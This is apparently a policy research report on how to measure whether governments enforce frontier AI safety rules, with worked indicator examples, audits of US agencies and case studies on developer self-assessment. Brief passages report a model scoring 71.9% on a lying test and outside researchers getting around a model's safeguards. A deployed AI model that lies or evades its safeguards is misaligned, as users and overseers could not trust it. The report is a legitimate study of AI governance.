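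Assessments of a country's AI rules depend on what researchers look for. Adams and colleagues single out a Peruvian decree because it is binding and covers several areas of responsible AI. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru's only provisions on general-purpose AI were prohibitions, with none on risk assessment, model evaluation or incident reporting. Both findings can be right, because a country may protect people from harmful uses of AI and still have no rules for the developers of the most capable models.

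The EU is at the top of the mapping partly because Schwab and colleagues drew their definitions and severity thresholds from the AI Act, as well as from OECD and G7 documents. They acknowledge that this favours the EU, and they took some precautions, such as setting a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does.

They also say that they did not observe how the rules are applied. They didn't check whether companies file the required reports, whether authorities act on them, or whether companies treat a weakly worded duty as binding. They recorded the powers each public body has on paper, but not its staff, budget or technical skill. They add that learning what happens in practice would require expert interviews, which they conducted only for Canada, Chile and Japan.

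### South Korea's scores

South Korea shows that a country can score well without a record of enforcement. Its AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The country does well on all three detailed instruments. It ranks in the top third of the Global Index, and its act would receive the highest mark for legal force from Prabhakar and colleagues. Schwab and colleagues found five binding provisions there on assessing systemic risk, more than in any other jurisdiction they studied.

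The Global Index stopped collecting data almost four months before the act took effect. Its scoring table has entries for adopted laws and for drafts, but none for a law that parliament has passed but that has not yet taken effect. The act could therefore earn full credit before anyone could take a formal step under it.

The other two assessments came after the act took effect, but neither method records formal steps against frontier developers. Their results would have been the same whether Korean authorities had by then taken ten such steps or none. Anyone who wants to know how the authorities have used the act has to look for requests, investigations and orders instead.

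### Why index builders rely on documents

One good reason to score documents is that a statute has a date and an official text, so someone who doubts a score can read the clause behind it. Another is that researchers can score documents from many countries at once, without any government's cooperation.

Information about practice is much less evenly available. Prabhakar and colleagues note that some evidence of implementation stays inside agencies and regulated companies, and that in China enforcement information is more public in some sectors than in others. If two regulators each sent developers ten binding requests for information but only one published them, a researcher counting published requests would record ten for one country and zero for the other, and would be measuring openness instead of enforcement.

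The Global Index looked for government misuse of AI, but it acknowledges that countries with little independent oversight may have unreported cases, while cases in more transparent countries may be more likely to be detected. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security altogether because they couldn't tell whether rules were unpublished or didn't exist.

Comparing documents has its own problems. Two legal terms can look alike in translation but work differently in practice. Prabhakar and colleagues also concede that their method can underrate a public institution that works well without detailed published rules. A method based on texts therefore favours governments that publish such rules. It might underrate Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models without an AI statute behind it.

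The defence of relying on document scores is strongest for an index of 135 countries, because most of them host no frontier developer and many have no binding rule that a regulator could apply to one. It is weaker for the few jurisdictions that regulate these companies directly, where there are few enough companies and regulators for a researcher to search for each formal step by name and note where secrecy makes the search unreliable. Document scores would still be needed there, because nobody can tell whether a regulator applied a rule without knowing what the rule required and when it took effect.

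## Which indicators show whether regulators apply their own rules to frontier developers?

To measure whether a regulator applies its rules, researchers first need a record of events. For each jurisdiction, the record lists the developers that meet the rule's threshold, the qualifying incidents (events that the rule, as written, requires someone to report or investigate), and every formal step the authorities took, with its date, legal basis and result. Researchers can calculate eight compliance indicators from this record and a few official documents.

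| Indicator | Formula | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers brought under the rule ÷ developers that meet its threshold | Official registers and filings; outside estimates of training compute |
| Use of powers | Legal powers used at least once ÷ powers held | The statute; published decisions |
| Response rate | Qualifying incidents followed by a formal step ÷ all known qualifying incidents | Company disclosures, press reports and incident databases; regulators' announcements |
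| Lag | Median number of days from incident to first formal step | The same sources, with dates |
| Escalation | Formal steps that move to the next stage ÷ all formal steps | Case files and court records |
| Own-rule share | Formal steps resting on the AI safety rule ÷ all formal steps against frontier developers | The legal basis cited in each step |
| Resources | Staff, or annual budget, ÷ covered developers | Budget documents and staff lists |
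| Late deadlines | The state's own deadlines missed or postponed ÷ all deadlines originally due by now | The statute, its amendments and official publications |

A post on an online forum suggests measuring how well AI regulators function by investigation velocity, enforcement ratio, guidance lag and staffing adequacy, but gives no formulas. Lag, response rate, late deadlines and resources are versions of those four measures that a researcher can calculate. Coverage, use of powers, escalation and own-rule share are working definitions without a published source.

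*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Internet Conference's assessment, is a partial precedent for counting formal steps. It used public searches to look for regulatory action on specific AI products, among other things. But it includes this action in a broader indicator of law and policy, so readers can't tell how often a regulator acted or against whom.

### How many developers a rule reaches

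A regulator has brought a developer under a rule once the two have a formal relationship, established for example by a registration, a required filing or an official designation. A public promise to comply doesn't count, because it gives the regulator no official record to act on.

The number of eligible developers is harder to establish. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers may need outside estimates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs. If four developers are eligible, each one changes coverage by 25 percentage points, so the names of the missing companies are more useful than the percentage.

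Coverage is most misleading when a government changes the threshold. Suppose ten developers qualify and four have filed, so coverage is 40%. If the legislature raises the threshold and only five developers still qualify, including the four that filed, coverage doubles to 80% although no more developers have filed. The government may have a good reason for the change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a threshold that rises over time so that the rule continues to affect only a small number of frontier systems. Researchers should therefore publish the number of eligible developers and the date of any threshold change alongside the ratio.

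Use of powers is the share of its legal powers that a regulator has used. If a law allows a regulator to demand documents, test models, order corrections, impose fines and suspend a product, and it has so far demanded documents and ordered one correction, it has used two of its five powers, or 40%. A researcher could draw the list of powers from the enforceability questions of Prabhakar and colleagues, then check whether the regulator has used each one.

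The indicator can mislead because it gives every power the same weight. A regulator may never need to suspend a product, and one that did so every month would probably have a badly designed rule. A regulator that has never used a routine power, such as requesting information, is more worrying. The calculation should exclude powers that have not yet taken effect.

### Responding to incidents

The response rate shows whether a regulator acts when something goes wrong, which is what most people want to know about it. Each incident counts once, so four letters about one security breach are one response. The formal step also has to concern the incident; a fine for an unrelated late filing in the same month would not count.

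The main problem with comparing response rates is that researchers can only count incidents they know about. Suppose two countries each have ten incidents and each regulator acts on three. If researchers learn of all ten in the first country but only four in the second, including the three its regulator acted on, the response rates are 30% and 75%, and the country with fewer known incidents looks better. Using the same outside sources for both countries helps, but a country where companies and journalists reveal little still has an advantage.

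A narrow rule, such as one that covers only incidents that kill people, may have no qualifying incidents for years. The response rate is then undefined, and researchers shouldn't record it as zero.

Measuring the median lag between an incident and a regulator's first formal step using only answered incidents rewards regulators that ignore difficult cases. Suppose a regulator faces eight incidents and takes its first formal step on six of them after 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 and 200 days. The median of these six is 40 days. If we include the two unanswered incidents and treat them as longer than any of the others, the median rises to 70 days. Another regulator that answered only one of its eight incidents, after 15 days, would appear faster if we counted only answered incidents. If we counted all eight, it would have no median because more than half are still open.

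The starting date of the count also matters, because a regulator can't act on an incident that a developer has concealed for three months. Researchers should therefore record both when the incident happened and when the authorities learned of it. A long gap between the two suggests that the developer was at fault or that the reporting rule was weak.

Escalation measures how often one enforcement step leads to the next, for example when an information request leads to an opened proceeding, or a proceeding to an order. A regulator can obtain a high rate by opening only the cases it is sure to win, and a low rate may mean that companies correct problems as soon as they receive a letter. It is better to leave out steps from the last few months, because they have had little time to lead to further action.

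### Two invented regulators

Suppose regulators A and B each face ten eligible developers and eight known qualifying incidents. Regulator A has brought nine developers under its rule, taken one formal step on each of six incidents, and escalated two of those steps. Regulator B has brought four developers under its rule and taken one formal step, which it escalated.

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
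|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Response rate | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Escalation | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

B has a perfect escalation rate even though it did nothing about seven of its eight incidents. Ranking regulators by escalation rate alone would therefore put the less active one first.

Chance is part of the explanation. A regulator that escalates one step in five over the long run has a one-in-five chance of scoring 100% if it takes only one step. The escalation score's denominator also leaves out every incident the regulator ignored. Dividing escalated steps by all known incidents corrects for this and gives 25% for A and 12.5% for B.

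Combining the three ratios into one score doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of weights would decide which regulator appeared more committed. With equal weights, A averages 66% and B 51%. If escalation gets half the weight and the other two ratios a quarter each, B leads 63% to 58%. There is no obvious reason to prefer one set of weights.

A also has better numbers than B but may not be more committed. Its six steps could all be routine letters to minor developers, while the one developer it has not covered could be the country's largest. B's single case could be an order that forced a prized national company to withdraw a model. The ratios help researchers find cases to examine, but researchers have to read those cases to learn what was at stake.

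### Legal basis, resources and deadlines

A regulator can take many steps against developers without using the AI safety rule. If five of A's six steps relied on data protection law and one on the AI safety rule, its own-rule share would be 17%. We would know that frontier developers in that country face an active authority but have very little evidence about the rule itself.

A low share doesn't always count against the government. If older law gives the regulator stronger powers or a quicker procedure, an official who wanted results would use it. A country with no AI safety rule has a share of zero whatever its authorities do. The subject of each step also matters, because a case against a frontier developer about personal data in a training set may have nothing to do with safety.

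Measuring resources per covered developer can make a regulator with poor coverage look well staffed. Suppose regulators A and B each have ten eligible developers. A has 45 employees and covers nine of the developers, while B has 40 employees and covers four. B has ten employees per covered developer to A's five, but only 4 per eligible developer to A's 4.5.

Headcounts can also include people whose main job is something else. The US government required its agencies to appoint chief AI officers to oversee their own use of AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Stanford HAI, 2025) found that 89% of the publicly named officers already held another post, such as chief information officer. In their 2025 budget requests, 65% of agencies asked for no specific AI funding, though budget uncertainty may have contributed. A count of chief AI officers would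 have greatly overstated the capacity agencies had added. For regulators of frontier developers, researchers should count full-time equivalents and separate technical staff from the rest.

Missed deadlines are the easiest of the eight indicators to check, since the law gives a date and the regulator either published the document by then or didn't. But a legislature can postpone a deadline shortly before the regulator would miss it, so researchers should record both the original date and the new one. They should also record the length of each delay, because publishing a guideline two weeks late is a much smaller failure than publishing it two years late. Most of the early deadlines in a new law concern guidance and appointments, so this indicator covers preparation better than action against companies.

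### An audit of the US government's own AI duties

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) is a good example of checking a state's compliance item by item. It examined whether US federal agencies had carried out the AI duties placed on them by two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The duties mostly concerned research, planning and the government's own use of AI, so the results don't show how the United States treats frontier developers. But the method would work for any law that gives officials specific tasks.

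The researchers read the three texts line by line and extracted every instruction that an official body "shall" do something, which gave them 45 duties. For each one they noted the responsible body, the required result and any deadline. They then searched public sources in October and November 2022 and coded the duty as implemented, not implemented or not known. They coded leniently, counting tasks completed after their deadlines as implemented and generally resolving ambiguities in the agencies' favour.

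They could verify only 12 of the 45 duties (27%) as implemented. Another 7 (16%) had not been implemented, and the status of the remaining 26 (58%) was unknown. The article's main text gives 11 implemented duties, but the counts in its appendix add up to 12, which fits the percentage.

The rate depends heavily on how the 26 unknown cases are counted. It would be 84% if agencies had quietly carried out all of them and 27% if they had carried out none. Leaving them out gives 12 of 19, or 63%. Any audit of a frontier AI regulator will face the same choice, because laws often tell officials to "consider" or "coordinate" something without requiring them to publish the result. It is best to report the unknown share separately, because a government has a transparency problem if outsiders can't check whether it carried out most of its duties, whatever the true rate is.

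The statute had no better record than the executive orders. Agencies had verifiably implemented 9 of 23 duties under the 2019 order, 2 of 16 under the 2020 order and 1 of 6 under the Act. All four of the Act's duties with deadlines remained undone. Six duties are too few to generalize about statutes, but this result is reason not to assume that the most formal instrument will have the most effect.

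Lawrence and colleagues then looked more closely at two duties that applied to many agencies. One required agencies with regulatory authority to publish plans describing their powers over AI and any rules they were considering. The 2019 order did not make clear which agencies this covered, and a member of the responsible committee did not answer the researchers' question about it. The researchers drew up their own list of 41 agencies and found plans from five.

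The five plans differed greatly. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 relevant statutes, more than 30 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. Both departments complied, so an indicator that records only whether a document exists would give them the same mark. It would also give the same mark to two regulators that met a deadline for guidance on frontier models, even if one issued a detailed manual and the other a page of generalities.

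The other duty required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies that might have been subject to it, 76% had not published one. Some of them may have had no AI to report, so the researchers also examined 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found to use AI, and 47% of those had no inventory. Narrowing the sample this way lowered the failure rate by 29 percentage points. Coverage of frontier developers would be just as sensitive to which developers count as eligible.

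Some published inventories were also incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted a facial recognition system run by its own Customs and Border Protection, even though the system has a public website and several published privacy assessments. The researchers could detect the omission because they had evidence from outside the inventory.

The auditors attribute the poor results mainly to a lack of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They don't rule out other causes, such as agencies giving low priority to an order that a departing president had signed in December 2020. Such an audit is a good way to measure how far agencies fall short of their duties, but researchers need interviews or internal documents to establish why.

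### What happened after the audit

After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation, some apparently because of the publicity. The researchers welcomed this but warned that a metric stops being reliable once agencies treat it as the goal.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows why. It was one of the eight agencies, but federal auditors found that it did not publish an inventory until March 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Its earlier response must therefore have been an explanation of some kind. In September 2026, its inspector general was still recommending an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI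 game* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had meanwhile checked 23 agencies against an overlapping set of duties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that ten had met all the requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. It made 35 recommendations to close the gaps. By July 2025 agencies had implemented four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

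Agencies complied much better with other duties. A 2024 White House memorandum required them to publish plans for complying with new rules on their own use of AI. Stanford HAI found that 86% of large agencies had filed a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order. The two figures cover different documents and different groups of agencies, so the comparison is imprecise, but the improvement is too large for those differences alone to explain. Of the 24 major agencies covered by a federal law on financial management, 19 met the deadline and the other five complied within weeks.

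Most agencies filed a plan, but few of the plans explained how their safeguards worked. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, 14 specified safeguards and oversight, and 9 explained how those safeguards worked. A researcher could report a success rate of 86% by counting the agencies that filed a plan, or 21% by counting how many of those plans explained their safeguards.

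In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the memorandum, and in April the White House replaced the memorandum itself. The rescission also removed the basis for an earlier assessment. In July 2024 GAO had closed its recommendation for a public roadmap of AI policy guidance because it judged that the executive order met the requirement. An audit therefore needs to use the rules in force on a fixed date, and to record separately when a government repeals a duty.

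Some agencies met a later requirement partly by reclassifying AI systems so that it no longer applied to them. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing before deployment and an appeal process, to every high-impact use of AI, or end that use. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how some complied, some reclassified their systems and a few appear to have missed the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four others to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which exempted them. The rule allows agencies to withdraw risky systems, but an agency could also relabel a system that staff still use, and outsiders would see the same compliance rate.

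Changes in reporting can also raise the numbers. Agencies disclosed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. A NASA spokeswoman said there had been no major change in the agency's actual use of AI. A regulator's count of formal steps could jump for the same reason.

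Auditors with access to internal records can detect problems that a public search would miss. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that the Department of Agriculture's inspector general examined 82 AI uses and found that 73 lacked the required security authorisation. The department's inventory relied entirely on self-reporting, so the auditors could not confirm that the list of 82 was complete. An outside researcher using published documents would have had to code most of these cases as unknown. Commercial secrecy and national security keep more of the record on frontier developers' regulators private, so a published audit by someone with internal access would probably add more than refining the ratios.

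## Whose evidence do governments rely on when they judge safety?

A regulator judging a frontier model often depends on self-reporting, much as the Department of Agriculture's auditors did. The developer knows how it trained the model, which dangerous abilities it tested for and what it found, but publishes only part of this.

Most safety decisions will probably draw on both the developer's assurances, such as its test results or a statement that hackers can't steal the model, and the findings of a state laboratory or independent auditor. An official who accepts an assurance has to trust that the developer ran the right tests and was honest about results that could delay a valuable product. Using an evaluator's findings requires less trust in the developer, but still some, because the evaluator usually needs the developer to hand over the model.

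### Three reliance indicators

Three indicators can describe how a state divides its trust. Like most of the compliance indicators, they are working definitions.

| Indicator | Formula or question | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Checked claims | Safety claims that someone other than the developer has checked ÷ all safety claims behind official decisions | Official decisions and the evidence they cite |
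| Influential findings | Evaluator findings that changed or conditioned an official decision ÷ all evaluator findings | Evaluation reports; the conditions in official decisions |
| Compelled access | Can the state obtain access to a model when the developer refuses? | Statutes and agreements; past refusals and their results |

Suppose a ministry lets a company release a model based on ten safety claims, three of which a state laboratory has checked. The share of checked claims is 30%. A claim should count as checked only if the evaluator could have discovered that it was false. Repeating a test on the model usually meets that standard, while reading the developer's summary of the test usually doesn't.

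Who chooses the claims to check also matters. If two of the ten claims are false and the laboratory picks three at random, it has a 53% chance of picking at least one false claim, since 56 of the 120 possible selections miss both. If the developer picks the three, the chance could be zero. The indicator is 30% either way, so researchers should record who chose the claims and how.

The share of an evaluator's findings that influence official decisions indicates whether officials listen to the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator reports 20 findings, of which 15 are reassuring and five reveal a problem, and officials attach conditions to a release because of four of the five. The indicator is only 20%, even though officials acted on 80% of the findings that called for action. The figure for adverse findings is therefore worth reporting separately. The indicator also misses problems that a developer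 quietly fixes before any official has to decide.

In June 2026 a finding from outside both the government and the developer led the US to restrict an AI model. Anthropic released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls that led the company to suspend access for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards.

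The evidence behind the second decision, to lift the controls on 30 June, is harder to assess. The commerce secretary said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the federal testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards. If so, someone other than the developer checked the main claim, but the public learned this from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

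Compelled access matters because developers can withdraw voluntary access. In September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with public testing bodies in the United States and Britain, though no rule required it, according to Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025). *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that all five major US developers had agreed by May 2026 to give CAISI early access.

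Four months later, Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly lost the chance to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to a White House request that US authorities test them first. Britain's share of checked claims could therefore fall without any change in British law or policy. A legal right of access would give a government a stronger bargaining position, but a state that doesn't host the developer may only be able to enforce that right by restricting sales.

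### What companies disclosed about their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

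*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public documents to assess whether companies had kept their commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met that indicator. It earned no point if the evidence was too weak or the researchers found none.

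The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group had two more months to publish evidence, but the researchers suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company changed its behaviour because of its promise.

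Security of model weights was the weakest area. The paper gives its average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because the tables give Palantir full marks and the text gives it none. Bounties and similar schemes for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, and red-teaming averaged 35%. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is misleading because companies that offered no audio or image generation got the points automatically.

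Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. They found evidence of red-teaming by outsiders at half the companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. For the other 14, the researchers found no evidence of a channel through which officials could learn more about a model's risks than the public could.

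These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and still scored badly. Publishing the details of a security system can also weaken it. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers accepted company documents as evidence and used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

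The researchers didn't accept every claim a company made. Salesforce got no point for citing its bounty programme for security flaws, because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

Vague promises were also hard to score. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. They would have agreed about half the time by chance, since slightly more than half of the final answers were yes. Even with access to a company's files, an official would have had the same difficulty deciding whether the company had "empowered" its safety team.

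### Companies as judges of their own safety rules

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading developers made more specific promises. They agreed to maintain and follow safety frameworks, which define dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several apparent departures from these frameworks. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks company safety policies, so these are examples chosen by a critic, and the companies dispute some of the interpretations.

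In the clearest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having high cyber capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators found the wording clear.

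The dispute with Google was about whether it had to repeat its evaluations. An update to its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then that it had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. Gallagher suspects, based only on timing, that the update ran on a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later.

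In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. A regulator that relied on such a declaration would still need to know how much the company stood to lose by reaching the opposite conclusion.

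In each of the four disputes, the company interpreted its own rule, and no independent body could settle the disagreement before the release. A state accepts this arrangement when it treats a developer's framework as evidence. The arrangement also affects binding law, because Californian and New York statutes and the EU's code of practice all build on frameworks that developers write themselves. A critic chose the four cases, so they can't tell us how often developers depart from their frameworks.

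### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers do part of the regulator's work. Under the US Organization Designation Authorization programme, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can delegate parts of aircraft certification to an approved organisation. Boeing held such an authorisation, so its own employees did some of the certification work on its aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

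The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

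*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process in certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes, until after the first one. A compliance indicator could have given the FAA a perfect score despite that gap in its understanding.

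Compelled access would not have revealed the problem either. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft if the manufacturer withheld evidence, a stronger power than most AI evaluators have, but officials had to know which evidence to ask for. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that investigators for the Democratic majority on a House committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA in several instances. When the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure announced the final report, it also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

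Committee Republicans called that report partisan, but the inspector general's account also describes a regulator that did not understand what it had approved. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests took place after two fatal crashes, while the FAA was deciding under intense public attention whether the aircraft could fly again. A test that an agency runs itself may therefore not be independent, and researchers should find out whether the developer helped to design it or was present for it.

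The FAA was probably in a stronger position when it relied on Boeing than AI regulators are when they rely on developers. It had long experience of certifying airliners, and it wrote the safety standards that Boeing's employees applied. An AI law that asks developers to follow their own frameworks lets them set much of the standard as well as do the testing.

### Sound reliance among medicines regulators

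Medicines regulators often choose to rely on others' work. A small country may not have the specialists to assess every new vaccine, and repeating a competent assessment would delay treatment for little benefit. The World Health Organization's *Good Reliance Practices in the Regulation of Medical Products* (2021) therefore encourages regulators to give significant weight to assessments by other regulators or trusted institutions. A regulator that relies on such an assessment remains responsible for its own decision and should be open about whose work it used and why.

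Suppose a regulator receives an application for a vaccine that a larger agency has already approved. It can obtain that agency's assessment, confirm that the product is the same, and consider whether local conditions, such as a lack of refrigeration, change the balance of benefits and risks. It then makes its own decision and publishes the reasons. The regulator hasn't repeated the clinical trials, but it knows what evidence it is using and can reject the other agency's conclusion.

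Relying on another public authority's review of a vaccine is different from relying on the manufacturer. The manufacturer usually runs the trials, but the authority has examined the results. The system only works if that authority examined them properly. If every country relied on the others, no public authority would have checked the vaccine.

A country without a frontier developer could handle AI models in the same way, using another state's evaluation instead of building a large laboratory. For the share of checked claims, a foreign evaluation should count only if the relying state has seen the evidence and methods behind it. Secrecy currently makes this difficult with American evaluations. CAISI's reports have halted. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had also still not published its voluntary framework for testing frontier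 models on 10 September 2026, weeks after completing it. Close allies may receive more in private, but outsiders can't see that evidence and so can't count it.

### How much a regulator can leave to the developer

Governments have to rely on developers for some evidence. Developers train the models, see early versions and can study their behaviour for months before anyone else has access. Gallagher criticises the results of letting companies lead, but accepts that there was a reasonable case for it because companies understood their systems best and conventional regulation couldn't keep pace. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, goes further and argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. A regulator that repeated every test could delay useful products and do the tests less well than the developers did.

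Part of the case for verification comes from other industries. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US regimes that enforce security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified verification as one of four foundations, along with institutional capacity, clear requirements and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The study covers protection against threats such as theft, and its conclusions come from case studies and interviews, so it can't establish how much verification AI safety needs.

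A regulator can use developers' knowledge without accepting their conclusions. In the strictest system that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI, a developer first registers its model and assesses itself. Officials then review its security plan and inspect the company, and government specialists try to break into its systems. The developer still supplies most of the information, but it must expect someone to test its claims. The researchers warn that this system would place the greatest burden on industry. They expect self-regulation, the least burdensome option, to produce uneven and generally weaker security.

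Checking also requires an adequate standard. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework required almost nothing. Gallagher points to US financial reporting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply. An AI equivalent would still need developers' expertise, but developers wouldn't make the final decision about the rules.

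A state only needs to be able to verify the claims on which serious decisions depend, either itself or through someone independent. Without that ability, it leaves the judgement to the developer, even if an official signs the decision. Researchers who count a regulator's technical staff should therefore note how many could run the necessary tests, and include any outside experts the government can call on. A state with five such people and a narrow set of questions may be better placed to judge safety than one with fifty who only review company reports.

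## How can a measure of commitment be tested?

Researchers could calculate a regulator's response rate correctly and still not measure commitment. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to describe. Researchers can't check it directly, because nobody knows a government's true level of commitment to compare with the score. They have to gather evidence for it at each stage: defining the concept, choosing items, coding them, combining them, and comparing the finished scores with other information.

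### Defining the concept and choosing the items

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word from the specific definition a researcher adopts. They argue that we should judge a measure only against the adopted definition. For example, someone may argue that substantive commitment shouldn't be defined by conduct, because a government with sincere intentions but no money is also committed. That is a disagreement about the definition, so data on regulators can't settle it.

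Once the definition is fixed, content validation means checking whether the items leave out part of the concept or include something outside it. Adcock and Collier give an example of each from research on democracy. Several scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but, when measuring suffrage, considered only whether men could vote. Another scholar's measure of democracy included the share of votes won by parties other than the largest, which critics said measured the party system rather than democracy.

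None of the eight compliance ratios measures what the government gave up. A fuller record would note whether each formal step involved a domestic developer, whether it delayed or restricted a product, and whether another ministry publicly opposed it.

Indicators unrelated to commitment can affect how an index ranks countries. In an audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI, Adeleke and colleagues removed one indicator at a time and recalculated the ranks. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources changed the ranks most, by 34 places in total. That is a small shift across 135 countries, but anyone who used the ranks to compare commitment to AI safety would partly be comparing how countries generate electricity.

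Sometimes the items have to differ between countries. Adcock and Collier describe a study of political participation in five countries that counted party membership in four of them but campaign work in the United States, where party membership means something different. Similarly, one AI regulator may act through published orders and another by summoning executives to a meeting they can't legally refuse. Counting only orders would miss the second regulator's actions. Each substitution could also let researchers favour a country, so they should publish the scores with and without it.

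### Agreement between coders

Coding turns a messy record into data, and two careful people may code the same record differently. Suppose coders A and B each read about the same 100 incidents and decide whether a formal step followed each one.

| | B: step followed | B: no step |
|---|---|---|
| A: step followed | 2 | 4 |
| A: no step | 4 | 90 |

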